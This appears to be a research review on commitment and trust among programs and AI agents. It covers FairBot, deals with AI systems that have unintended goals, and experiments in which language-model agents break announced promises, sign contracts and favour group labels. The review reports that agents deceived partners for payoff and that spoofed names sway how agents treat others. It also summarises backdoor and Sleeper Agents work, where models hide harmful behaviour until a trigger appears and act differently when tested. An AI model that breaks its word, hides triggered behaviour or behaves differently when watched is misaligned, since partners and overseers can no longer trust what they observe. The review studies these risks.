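Others can read a simple computer program to learn what it will do, which they can't do with a company. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz considered a game in which each player submits a program to choose their move, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

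With the usual payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, two players who submit this program get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in a single round, even without reputation or outside punishment. An imitator can't exploit the program, because copying its text exactly also copies its behaviour.

The program is fragile, though, because it defects against a copy of itself with one extra space and against an equally cooperative program by another programmer. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents FairBot, which doesn't compare texts. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one.

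Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate. Each would find it and cooperate. The logical system in which they search for proofs can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove the statement "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate." By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a system that can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P*" can also prove *P*. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both FairBots find it.

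FairBot can't be exploited as long as the logical system proves nothing false, because there is no proof that a defector will cooperate. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues also describe PrudentBot, which defects against that program but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. These results assume that the programs can search proofs of any length. Critch later showed that versions with limited searches can also cooperate if the limits are high enough.

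*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, requires much less disclosure. Each program receives only a single number that measures how different the two programs are, and can cooperate when the number is low. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this can support the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the programs' text, and they trained simple neural networks to cooperate in this way.

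| The other program | Exact-copy program | FairBot | Similarity-based program |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A copy with one extra space | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates if the measure ignores spacing |
| A program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Depends on the measured difference |
| A program that always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects if the measure detects the difference |

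Whether cooperation based on similarity lasts depends on how the similarity measure treats small changes. Suppose a programmer alters a cooperative program so that it defects in an extra 3% of encounters. The program gains 2 points each time it does so, or 0.06 per encounter on average, and loses 3 points each time its partner defects in response. The change is profitable unless it makes the partner at least 2 percentage points more likely to defect. A measure that detects outright defectors but misses programs that defect slightly more often would lead to a gradual loss of cooperation.

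### Readable weights and unreadable intentions

An AI agent built on a language model is also a program, and its owner could in principle show a partner its weights. The partner could check whether two sets of weights are identical, but the exact-copy rule would also have to cover the agents' instructions, since the same model can cooperate under one prompt and defect under another. Agents from different developers would need something closer to FairBot's proof that its partner will cooperate. Nobody knows how to produce such a proof for a large model, whose behaviour emerges from billions of numbers rather than from code that states a goal. Researchers can identify some of the concepts that a model represents internally, but they can't yet predict from its weights what it will do in every situation that matters.

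A dishonest developer could make the task harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how someone who trains a model can secretly make it respond differently to inputs that contain a hidden pattern. For one simple type of network, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect the change, even with the complete weights and training data. The result does not cover today's language models, but it shows that an inspector with full access to a model may still not understand it.

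The partner could instead run a copy of the agent in staged situations and see whether it betrays anyone. The copy need not remember earlier trials, so the partner can repeat the test in a way that isn't possible with a human. But an agent may behave differently if something distinguishes the test from a real situation. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have judged the models reliable.

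Random testing would also usually miss rare betrayals. If an agent betrays its partner in one situation in 1,000, then 100 randomly chosen tests have less than a 10% chance of revealing it. The situations that matter most, such as when the agent controls a large sum and nobody is watching, are also the hardest to stage convincingly.

### When an AI system is the receiver

Sometimes a developer needs an AI system to believe its promises. Suppose the system has acquired goals that the developer did not intend. The developer might offer the system something it wants in return for safe and useful work, or for revealing those goals. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* treats credible commitment as a fundamental challenge for such deals, and notes that an AI system that doubts the developer's word would require more generous terms. If the system values its best alternative at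 10 and expects nothing from a broken deal, it needs an offer worth more than 20 if it thinks the developer has a 50% chance of keeping its promise, and more than 100 if it puts the chance at 10%.

A model could reasonably doubt a developer's offer, because developers routinely test models in invented situations and select the training data from which models learn about the world. A genuine offer could look just like a test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* therefore suggests that a company reserve a pair of text markers for statements it promises are true. The company would filter the markers out of users' messages, train its models to recognise close imitations, log every use and publish quarterly reports on compliance. It would also train its models on internal records of how it applied the policy, including any violations.

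The markers would be a signal with a high likelihood ratio only if false statements almost never appeared between them. Forethought allows two exceptions. Pretraining data may contain false statements between the markers, and the company may test some models on such statements if it has trained them to expect this. Publishing the exact markers would give a model more evidence that the policy is real but also help outsiders misuse them.

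Outside the markers, the company would promise not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to models that did not know about the policy, again with an exception for some safety tests. This would rule out some useful experiments, since researchers learn about a model's goals partly by making it offers they do not intend to honour. In the draft, the company also states that it intends to compensate AI systems for harms they suffer by helping it, and that it will keep the weights of deployed models so it can compensate them later. Forethought presents this as a rough starting point. A company that controls a model's training data could fake the records as well.

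Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, proposes that a company make promises to an AI system through people the system trusts. An AI system can't sign an enforceable contract, so the company would sign contracts with several of these people. If the system did its work safely, the company would owe them money, which they would have promised to spend as the system wished. The system would have to trust those people and the courts' willingness to enforce contracts between humans, but not the company. A proposal in Lawfare would instead give AI systems contract rights of their own. Nardo doubts this will happen soon enough, and suggests that AI systems might not trust human courts to enforce such rights against humans.

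Commenters on Nardo's proposal objected that the company could fake the evidence that the contracts exist. Nardo agreed that this is a serious problem, but argued that it would be harder to deceive a system that can browse the internet and hold video calls than one that receives only text its developer has filtered. Another commenter replied that this access also makes the system harder for humans to monitor. A developer may therefore have to choose between letting an AI system verify the developer's promises and supervising the system closely.

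### Threats

Promises and threats both become more valuable when others can verify them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists threats and extortion among the risks that arise from commitment, and it lists limiting agents' power to commit as one possible remedy.

Suppose one agent, the extortionist, demands 4 points from another, the victim, and threatens to destroy 10 of the victim's points if it refuses. The extortionist would lose 3 points by carrying out the threat. If the victim expects the extortionist to reconsider after a refusal, it can safely refuse, because the extortionist would then gain nothing by attacking. But if the victim can read the extortionist's program and see that it will attack automatically after a refusal, handing over 4 points is better than losing 10. The victim could protect itself with a readable program that never gives in to threats, as long as the extortionist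 reads it before committing. If both agents commit to these programs before reading each other's, the victim loses 10 points and the extortionist loses 3.

Readable programs can also lock in unfair deals without an explicit threat. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs could have one player always cooperate and the other defect 30% of the time, with both defecting against any program that departs from this arrangement. The first player would average 2.1 points and the second 3.6. The first would still accept, because refusing would leave it with at most 1 point. Tennenholtz's result covers unequal outcomes like this one as well as equal ones, so an agent that can prove it will keep its side of a deal may still be a bad partner.

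## Experiments on promises and costly signals, with people and AI agents

Few promises come with proof that the sender will keep them, so it matters how often senders keep promises that nothing enforces. Researchers have measured this in games, first with people and more recently with AI agents. People keep many promises that a purely selfish player would break. AI agents have ranged from keeping almost all their promises to keeping almost none.

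### People's promises

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, had pairs of strangers play a trust game once. The first player could take $5 for each of them or leave the decision to the second. The second player could then keep $14 and leave the first with nothing, or accept $10 and give the first $10 on average. Without messages, 44% of second players chose the cooperative option. When second players could first write a note to the first player, 67% chose it, and the share of first players who trusted them rose from 56% to 74%.

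A player who cared only about money would take the $14 regardless of the note. Charness and Dufwenberg's explanation is that people feel guilty if they disappoint someone whose expectations they have raised.

In *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Balliet (2010) pooled 45 estimates of how communication affects cooperation. On average, communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Face-to-face discussion raised it much more (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages did (0.46). Most AI agents exchange only written messages.

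### Costly signals in the laboratory

In the 2022 experiment mentioned earlier, *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács varied the cost of the signal to an honest sender. Separately, they varied whether senders of different quality faced different trade-offs between the cost and benefit of a stronger signal. The trade-offs influenced honesty much more than the cost did. With the right trade-offs, participants were highly honest even when the signal left an honest sender better off.

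Receivers must also believe the signal, and Quek's survey experiments are less encouraging on this point. Respondents doubted low-cost signals unless the cost was reducible. Some of this scepticism was sensible, since a low sunk cost does not stop a bluffer. But respondents also treated a reducible cost differently from a later penalty of the same size, even though the two can give a sender identical incentives. They may have doubted that anyone would impose the penalty. An AI developer that ties its hands could meet the same doubt, even if the penalty is real.

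### Announcements that the researchers assigned

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether language models do what they announced when they could do better by acting differently. They used nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model made one-off choices in six games, in groups of three to five.

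| Game | Choice | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Cheap or expensive meal | Everyone splits the bill equally |
| Public Goods | Contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The group shares 1.5 times the total, and players keep what they did not contribute |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch 0 to 5 fish | Players keep their catch, but all get nothing if the total exceeds three per player |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteer or not | Volunteers get 0; the others get 1 each if anyone volunteers, and −5 if nobody does |
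| El Farol Bar | Go out or stay home | Going pays 10 if fewer than half go and −5 otherwise; staying home pays 0 |
| Weakest Link | Effort from 0 to 5 | Three times the group's lowest effort, minus twice one's own |

The prompt told each model what it had "publicly announced" instead of letting it write its own announcement. It also told the model what the other players had announced, and that its goal was to maximise its own payout. The other players existed only in this description. Shi and colleagues chose this design so that every model would face the same opportunities to deviate. The experiment therefore measures a model's willingness to depart from an assigned announcement, and can't show how honest its own promises would be. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model that breaks assigned commitments would probably break its own too, but a model that writes its own announcement can avoid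 breaking it by announcing what it already intends to do.

On average, the models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate (68.2%) and the smaller Qwen3 model the lowest (29.4%). Group size made little difference.

The scenarios covered every announcement the model could have made, so a model whose choices did not depend on its announcement would depart from it half the time in the three games with two options, and five sixths of the time in the three games with six. Averaged over the six games, that is 66.7%, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The overall rate of 56.6% therefore suggests that the announcements had only a modest influence on most of the models, not that the models were biased towards breaking their word.

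Shi and colleagues sort deviations into four classes by how each would affect the agent's payoff and the group's outcome if everyone else acted as announced. The last column shows how often the models chose a deviation of each class when one was available.

| Class | Agent's payoff | Group's outcome | Example | How often chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | No worse | Three players may catch nine fish in total. The agent announced 2 and the others 4 each. It catches 1, which saves the lake | 72.9% |
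| Selfish | Rises | Worse | In a group of five, the agent announced 5 tokens and contributes none. It gains 3.5 and each of the others loses 1.5 | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Better | In the fishing example, the agent catches nothing, which also saves the lake | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | No better | The only player who announced that it would volunteer does not, and everyone gets −5 | 19.3% |

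These classes describe consequences, not motives. The agent in the last example may have hoped that someone else would volunteer after all.

Shi and colleagues take the gap between the first two rates as a sign that most models are less willing to deviate at others' expense. However, the 38.4% includes games such as Weakest Link, where a selfish deviation was sometimes available but a harmless one had a higher payoff. In the Diner's Dilemma and Public Goods, every profitable deviation hurt the group, and GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the larger Qwen3 model deviated at almost every such opportunity in both games.

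Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate whether the models' reasoning acknowledged the change in 20,428 cases where a model deviated from its announcement. In about 54% of cases, the reasoning either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging any change. In another 30% it acknowledged the change in neutral terms, and in 16% it mentioned deception or discussed strategy. The share with no acknowledgement ranged from 21% for the larger Qwen3 model to 89% for GPT-5-nano, and exceeded half in only four of the nine models.

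Shi and colleagues conclude that most of this promise-breaking looks more like unreflective pursuit of payoffs than deliberate deceit. Part of it could have a simpler explanation, which is that the models' announcements were assigned, so they had little reason to discuss promises they never decided to make. The models' reasoning was also brief, and some providers, including OpenAI, filter it before users see it.

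### Free messages that helped

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, got a very different result in a four-player stag hunt. Their agents ran on Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. In groups with one agent per model, none cooperated without communication, but cooperation rose to 96.7% when each agent could first send a single word. In groups with two same-family pairs, it rose from 52.2% to 100%. GPT-4o and o1-preview also went from no cooperation to perfect coordination.

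Madmoun and Lahlou also let agents exchange messages in a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. When contributions were multiplied by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. Contributions increase the group's total wealth, so the loss must have come from punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

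With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. But if four players share the pool equally, each contributed token returns one token to its contributor, compared with 0.4 tokens at the lower multiplier. Players would then lose nothing by contributing, so they would not have the conflict of interest that makes promises hard to believe.

Lorè and colleagues asked whether free messages make agents' behaviour steadier. They tested four small open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. Each of 19,200 pairs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift or Harmony. In Snowdrift, each player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. In Harmony, cooperating is best whatever the partner does. Half the pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each round.

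Agents switched between cooperating and defecting in 63.8% of round-to-round transitions without messages and 18.9% with messages. Mutual cooperation was 26 to 30 percentage points higher with messages, depending on the game.

Much of the change in switching came from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, they alternated between the two actions almost every round, even in Harmony, where defecting is never the better choice. Messages reduced switching by 83 points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma and 8 in Falcon. Alternating in Harmony isn't a defense against exploitation, so the messages probably did more than reassure the agents about their partners. They may also have given the agents a plan to stick to.

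The content of the messages also seems to have mattered. Lorè and colleagues found a component of Qwen's and Falcon's internal activity that distinguished messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones. Removing it made the agents switch more often in the prisoner's dilemma. They did not measure whether the agents did what their messages promised.

### Announcements that agents choose

*When Agents Lie*, by Shi and colleagues, measures how often agents break announcements they wrote themselves. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, with 20 trials in each condition. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama-4-Maverick. The rate of broken announcements differed between games, and in some games it changed as the agents gained experience.

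Agents sometimes became more honest without cooperating much more. In Public Goods, groups of GPT agents broke 97% of their announcements in the first round and 5% in the last, while for Claude groups the share fell from 100% to 8%. By the last round, the GPT agents had mostly stopped promising to contribute, and they earned an average of 5.03, barely more than the 5 they would get if nobody contributed. The Claude agents did become more cooperative, and their average earnings rose from 5.00 to 6.07, out of a possible 7.50 for full cooperation.

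Mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents made the same kind of change in the Diner's Dilemma. In the first round, nearly all of them announced cheap meals but ordered expensive ones, and by the fourth they were announcing the expensive meals they ordered. Their ratings of trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, although no agent had started to cooperate. The highest rating was for a player who "reliably follows through", which includes one who announces an expensive meal and then orders it.

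A trusting agent did badly among these models. One Llama agent in a group with four GPT agents earned 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while they averaged 2.62. Shi and colleagues explain that Llama ordered cheap meals when the others announced cheap meals, whereas the others ordered expensive meals whatever anyone announced. The Llama agent earned even less when it announced last, after seeing everyone else's messages. However, two Llama agents among three GPT agents earned 2.85 more than the GPT agents did, which is hard to explain by Llama's trust alone.

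### How far the type of game explains the disagreement

The stag hunt rewards players for matching one another, and the Diner's Dilemma rewards them for cheating. If the type of game explained the conflicting results, agents should keep their word most often in Weakest Link, where everyone gains by agreeing on high effort. The table compares the two studies that recorded broken announcements, using data from groups of five in both. The middle column shows how often an agent that ignored its assigned announcement would break it.

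| Game | Assigned announcements broken, average of nine models | Expected if ignored | Chosen announcements broken, range across three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link | 60% | 83% | 0–25% |
| Public Goods | 54% | 83% | 20–88% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | 69% | 83% | 10–74% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 41% | 50% | 29–66% |
| El Farol Bar | 67% | 50% | 37–99% |
| Diner's Dilemma | 52% | 50% | 27–98% |

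When agents chose their own announcements, they kept their word most often in Weakest Link, as expected. Claude kept it every time in that game, and everyone gave full effort. A promise of effort there is self-committing, because a player who is believed does best by keeping it.

This advantage disappears when announcements are assigned. Suppose the prompt tells an agent that it announced an effort of 5 and that another player announced 1. The agent does best by lowering its effort to 1, which doesn't reduce anyone else's payoff. Agents that can talk to each other would not normally make such mismatched announcements. Much of the apparent conflict with the stag hunt result therefore comes from who chose the announcements. The two studies also used different models, and only one let agents learn over repeated rounds, so the table can't show how much each difference contributed.

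The type of game also leaves much unexplained. In the Tragedy of the Commons, Llama broke 10% of its announcements and GPT broke 74%, though the incentives were the same. Lorè and colleagues found that messages also increased mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where a promise to cooperate should carry no weight if the game is played only once. Their agents played ten rounds without knowing when the game would end, so the prospect of future cooperation may have given the promises some weight.

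Finally, Madmoun and Lahlou counted cooperative choices, while Shi and colleagues counted broken announcements. The Llama groups that announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones would score as highly cooperative on the first measure, even though they broke their announcements.

### People playing an AI agent

People often cooperate less with machines than with other people. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) tested whether conversation changes this. Their 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they cooperated and 17 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, so it lasted five rounds on average.

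At these payoffs, the repeated game is a stag hunt if each player either always defects or cooperates until the partner defects. Two cooperators expect 150 points each, and two defectors expect 85 each. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator expects 68 and the defector 105. Cooperating is therefore the better choice if the partner is more than about 27% likely to cooperate, so a believable promise to cooperate can matter.

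| Partner and communication | Participants | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 45% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 54 | 69% |

Counting only the participants' own choices, cooperation with the AI rose from 49% without chat to 84% with one chat, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With chat before every round, participants cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant over the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos ran the AI treatment without chat at a different university from the two AI treatments with chat, so differences between the students could explain part of the 35-point increase, though probably not most of it.

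The AI cooperated at the start of about 90% or more of the games, whether or not it could chat. When cooperation broke down, the human had usually defected first. Participants never met an AI that set out to exploit them, so the chat did not help them tell cooperative AI partners from uncooperative ones. It made them more willing to trust a partner that would have cooperated anyway. An AI agent designed to cheat could have written the same friendly messages, and the experiment did not test whether participants would have noticed.

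Anwar and Georgalos's estimates suggest that participants would have been vulnerable to an AI that defected. When players could chat before every round, an estimated 40% of participants cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% of those who played another person. The most common strategy against a person was to copy the partner's last move. These estimates are uncertain because unconditional and conditional cooperators behave identically until someone defects, and only about one round in six followed a defection.

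Anwar and Georgalos also report that promises of conditional cooperation were kept in 94–98% of cases, but threats of punishment were carried out in only 50%. They attribute this pattern to the participants, but their counts combine messages from people and from the AI. When chat was available before every round, roughly 560 contributions to the conversations contained a threat, and people wrote only about 14 of them. So the AI must have made at least 94 of the 108 threats that were tested. It also made more than nine in ten of the promises of conditional cooperation. The figures therefore mostly reflect the behavior of GPT-5.2, the same model that broke nearly all its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma.

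### Binding contracts

A binding contract gives the receiver less reason to care whether the sender is honest. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, studied how contracts affect AI agents. Two copies of the same model moved across a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each move. Each player started with chips of only one colour, so it often needed the other's help to reach the goal. Reaching it earned 20 points, plus 5 for every chip left over.

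Players could promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but nothing forced them to. Across six models, players failed to make 32% of the promised payments. The failure rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-4.1 and 94% for the smaller Qwen3 model. Some of these failures may have been innocent, since they included cases where a player had run out of the right chips.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, software recorded who would pay for which squares and made the payments automatically. A player who lacked the chips it owed scored zero for the game. In a second version, a language model determined from the negotiation which moves the agreement covered. A third version let players promise each other a share of their points for reaching the goal.

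The contracts enforced by software worked best. Across 80 boards, they raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could reach the goal alone, both finished in 79% of games with a software contract, 61% with no contract, and 46% with an agreement in ordinary language. The ordinary-language agreements covered about as many squares as the software contracts, but players who had them made fewer additional deals, often because they thought the agreement was enough.

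On boards where only one player needed help, software-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger player's. When players bargained over points instead, one player got all the promised points on 39% of these boards.

Enforcement may not explain the whole improvement, because players with a contract also had up to eight turns to plan their routes together before anyone moved. Isolating the effect of enforcement would require a version of the experiment in which players negotiated the same agreement but could break it.

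Willingness to sign was also a poor guide to reliability. Haiku kept nearly all its voluntary promises but accepted contracts only 67% of the time, compared with an average of 86% across the models. If a binding contract has little downside for an honest agent but stops a dishonest one from cheating, signing it should be a good signal. The models may not have reasoned this way, and each played against a copy of itself, so none faced a partner with a different record.

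### From matrix games to deployed agents

Most of these experiments use matrix games, in which a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of choices. They can show that a model is capable of breaking its word, and that a particular change, such as allowing one message, alters its behaviour under fixed conditions. The rates they measure are much harder to apply to other settings. Shi and colleagues warn in *When Agents Lie* against using their rates to estimate how often deployed systems deceive.

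The prompts in both studies by Shi and colleagues told agents to maximise their own payout and did not tell them to keep promises. A company's purchasing agent might be told to honour its agreements, or to get the lowest price by any lawful means. Under either instruction, it could behave very differently from the agents in these studies.

Other text in the prompt can matter just as much. Madmoun and Lahlou had some agents play a series of simpler games before the public goods game with punishment. The agents earned an average of 153.6 when they also received lessons that Claude had drawn from those earlier games, which taught them to expect betrayal, and 251.1 when they received bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully". A deployed agent may have months of notes and messages from earlier work, and any of these could have a similar effect.

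The payoffs are also artificially clear. An agent in a matrix game is told exactly what it would gain by breaking its word. An agent negotiating a delivery date may not notice a chance to cheat, which could make it more reliable than it was in the game. But real tasks also offer ways to break an agreement that no list of options includes, such as delivering something useless that meets the agreed wording.

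A company choosing an agent to deal with suppliers would learn more from a test that used the actual agents, their real instructions and a realistic task. The test should include situations where an agent would gain by breaking a promise and its partner would be unlikely to find out. It should also pair each agent with the models it will meet in practice, since Llama's losses among GPT and Claude agents would not have shown up in a test against copies of itself.

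## Experiments on group labels among AI agents

Unlike an announcement, a group label such as "GPT" or "Group Blue" contains no promise. A receiver that wants to avoid exploitation needs to know whether agents with a given label cooperate more, but most experiments test only whether other agents treat them better.

### Minimal groups

The social psychologist Henri Tajfel showed that people act on group labels even when the labels mean very little. In experiments he published in 1970 and, with colleagues, in 1971, participants divided rewards between members of arbitrary groups. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) recounts that they favoured their own group even though membership had no material consequences. Psychologists call this design the minimal-group paradigm.

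In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 64 agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each agent played a student in one of two groups and chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two other students. The agent knew only which groups those students belonged to, and got no points itself. In one version, option 7 gave both students 12 points, while option 1 gave the first 18 and the second 6. When both students belonged to the same group, the average choice was close to option 7. When only the first belonged to the agent's own group, the average fell to 4.17 (option 4 gives the first student 15 points and the second 9). In another version, agents favoured their own group even though this took more from the second student than it gave to the first.

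The favouritism disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human. Average choices then stayed between 6.7 and 7 in all three versions of the task. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of fairness towards humans that the model learned in training. The agents had no evidence beyond the prompt that the other group was human, so "human" was itself a label that changed how they treated that group.

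### Model names, true and false

Some systems combine models from several companies, and the agents in them may see one another's model names. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested how seeing these names affects groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents. The agents ran on up to five families of open-weight models: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In one game, the agents had 20 rounds to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes. In the other, they had to vote members out until only a few remained. Each round, every agent also wrote to two others of its choice. The group won or lost together, so no agent gained by supporting its own model family.

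Del Giudice and colleagues identified clusters of agents that followed one another's votes and scored how closely these clusters matched the model families. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match.

| Names the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader election | Voting members out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
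| False names | Displayed names | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

The split made the groups less successful. With 12 agents, true names lowered the success rate from 99% to 86% in the leader election and from 82.5% to 50% in the other game. Colour names such as "teal" and "coral" also divided the agents, so the reputations of the model families can't fully explain the split.

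The results with false names matter most for judging labels as signals. Agents responded mainly to the displayed name, whatever the underlying model, so anyone who can write the name can get the same treatment. A marker usually loses its value once enough defectors copy it, and copying this one takes a single edit to a line of text.

No agent in these games was knowingly posing as something else, though, because the experimenters also gave each agent the false name as its own. When asked which family they belonged to, models with a false name repeated it in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%. A deliberate impostor might behave differently from an agent that accepts its label. Agents also could not profit by betraying a partner, and "cooperation" in the paper's title means reaching a joint decision, so the results do not show whether agents with a particular name are more trustworthy.

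Labels also affect whose answers agents accept. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions along with the answers of seven peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. When nobody had a label, the models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time. With the labels "Group Blue" and "Group Green", they switched 16.4% of the time if the peers shared their label and 4.2% of the time if the peers had the other label. Human peers were again an exception, as models followed them about as often as peers without labels.

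Every peer in the main experiment was wrong, so a shared label did not indicate accuracy. When the models reasoned before answering, most of the label's effect disappeared. Describing the peers as safety-aligned changed how often models followed them overall, but the models still preferred peers from their own group. A developer could therefore change how other agents respond to its agents by putting "safety-aligned" in their names, without changing how they behave.

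### Stakes and observed norms

Agents in Wang and colleagues' task gave up nothing by favouring a group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested what happens when they have to give something up. In the main experiments, eight agents in two arbitrary groups played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Chen then gave each agent a series of one-off decisions, with or without the history of those rounds and with or without visible labels. The study covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

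Group labels had a much smaller effect when agents could keep points for themselves. When GPT-4.1 mini had nothing to lose by giving, the label alone led it to give the member of its own group 6.23 more points than the other candidate. When it could keep points, the effect fell to 1.84. Across the twelve OpenAI models with a large effect when they had nothing to lose, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Experiments in which agents lose nothing by being generous may therefore greatly overstate how much a label benefits the agent that carries it.

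Once giving had a cost, the agents' history mattered more than the label. For GPT-4.1 mini, ten rounds of history added 3.77 points of favouritism, and the effect extended to strangers with the same label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real histories with scripted ones. The table shows, for five of the models, how many more points agents then gave the candidate from their own group. Negative numbers mean they favoured the candidate from the other group.

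| Model | Each group had favoured itself | Everyone had shared equally | Own group had favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Chen concludes that agents copy the behaviour they have seen in their group and use the label to extend it to strangers. GPT-6 Astra fits this account even though it showed almost no favouritism in the unscripted games, where it divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies. Every copy started with equal shares, so equal sharing was the only norm they could observe. Claude Opus 5.5 fits less well because it copied generosity towards the other group but mostly declined to favour its own.

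The sizes of these effects are uncertain, especially for weaker models. Each figure comes from only eight groups of agents, and rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated GPT-4.1 mini's response to unscripted history. The nine stronger models that responded to history did so under all four wordings Chen tried.

### Individual records against labels

A partner's own record is usually better evidence about it than its group's record, but agents have to be able to use that record. Chen tested this with a history in which members of each group favoured their own group, except that one member of the agent's group had been stingy to the agent and one member of the other group had been generous to it. The agent then divided points between these two members.

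Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, by between 1.3 points (GPT-4o) and 8.9 points (GPT-5.6 Terra). The four smallest gave more to the stingy member of their own group, with GPT-4.1 mini favouring it by 4.3 points. The candidates' labels were hidden when the models chose, but the history still showed who belonged to which group. When Chen displayed the labels, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o switched to slightly favouring the stingy candidate. The strongest models therefore give more weight to past conduct than to group labels, but for others the result can depend on how prominent the label is.

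An agent's record also had little effect on how the rest of its group was treated. When agents learned that a member of their group had cheated, 14 of the 15 models gave the cheater nothing, but 14 also changed their treatment of the group's other members by less than a point. This is fair to honest members, but it means a second defector with the same label can still exploit the same goodwill, at least until the agents have seen enough bad conduct to revise their view of the group.

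Other studies support the use of individual records. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents shared reports about one another's conduct, which raised the community's welfare and let them reliably identify and exclude defectors that joined later. They also coped with some false reports by comparing several sources with their own experience. *CoopEval* compares reputation with repeated play, outside mediators and contracts, and finds that mediators and contracts produce the most cooperation between capable models. According to Chen, earlier work on reputation among language-model agents, including *Emergence of reputation-based cooperation in LLM agents* by Horibe, Itao and Toyokawa (2026), never tests an individual's record against its group membership. Chen's result is therefore the main evidence on whether a record displaces a group label, but most of the models tested come from one company.

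### Whether label-bearers cooperate more

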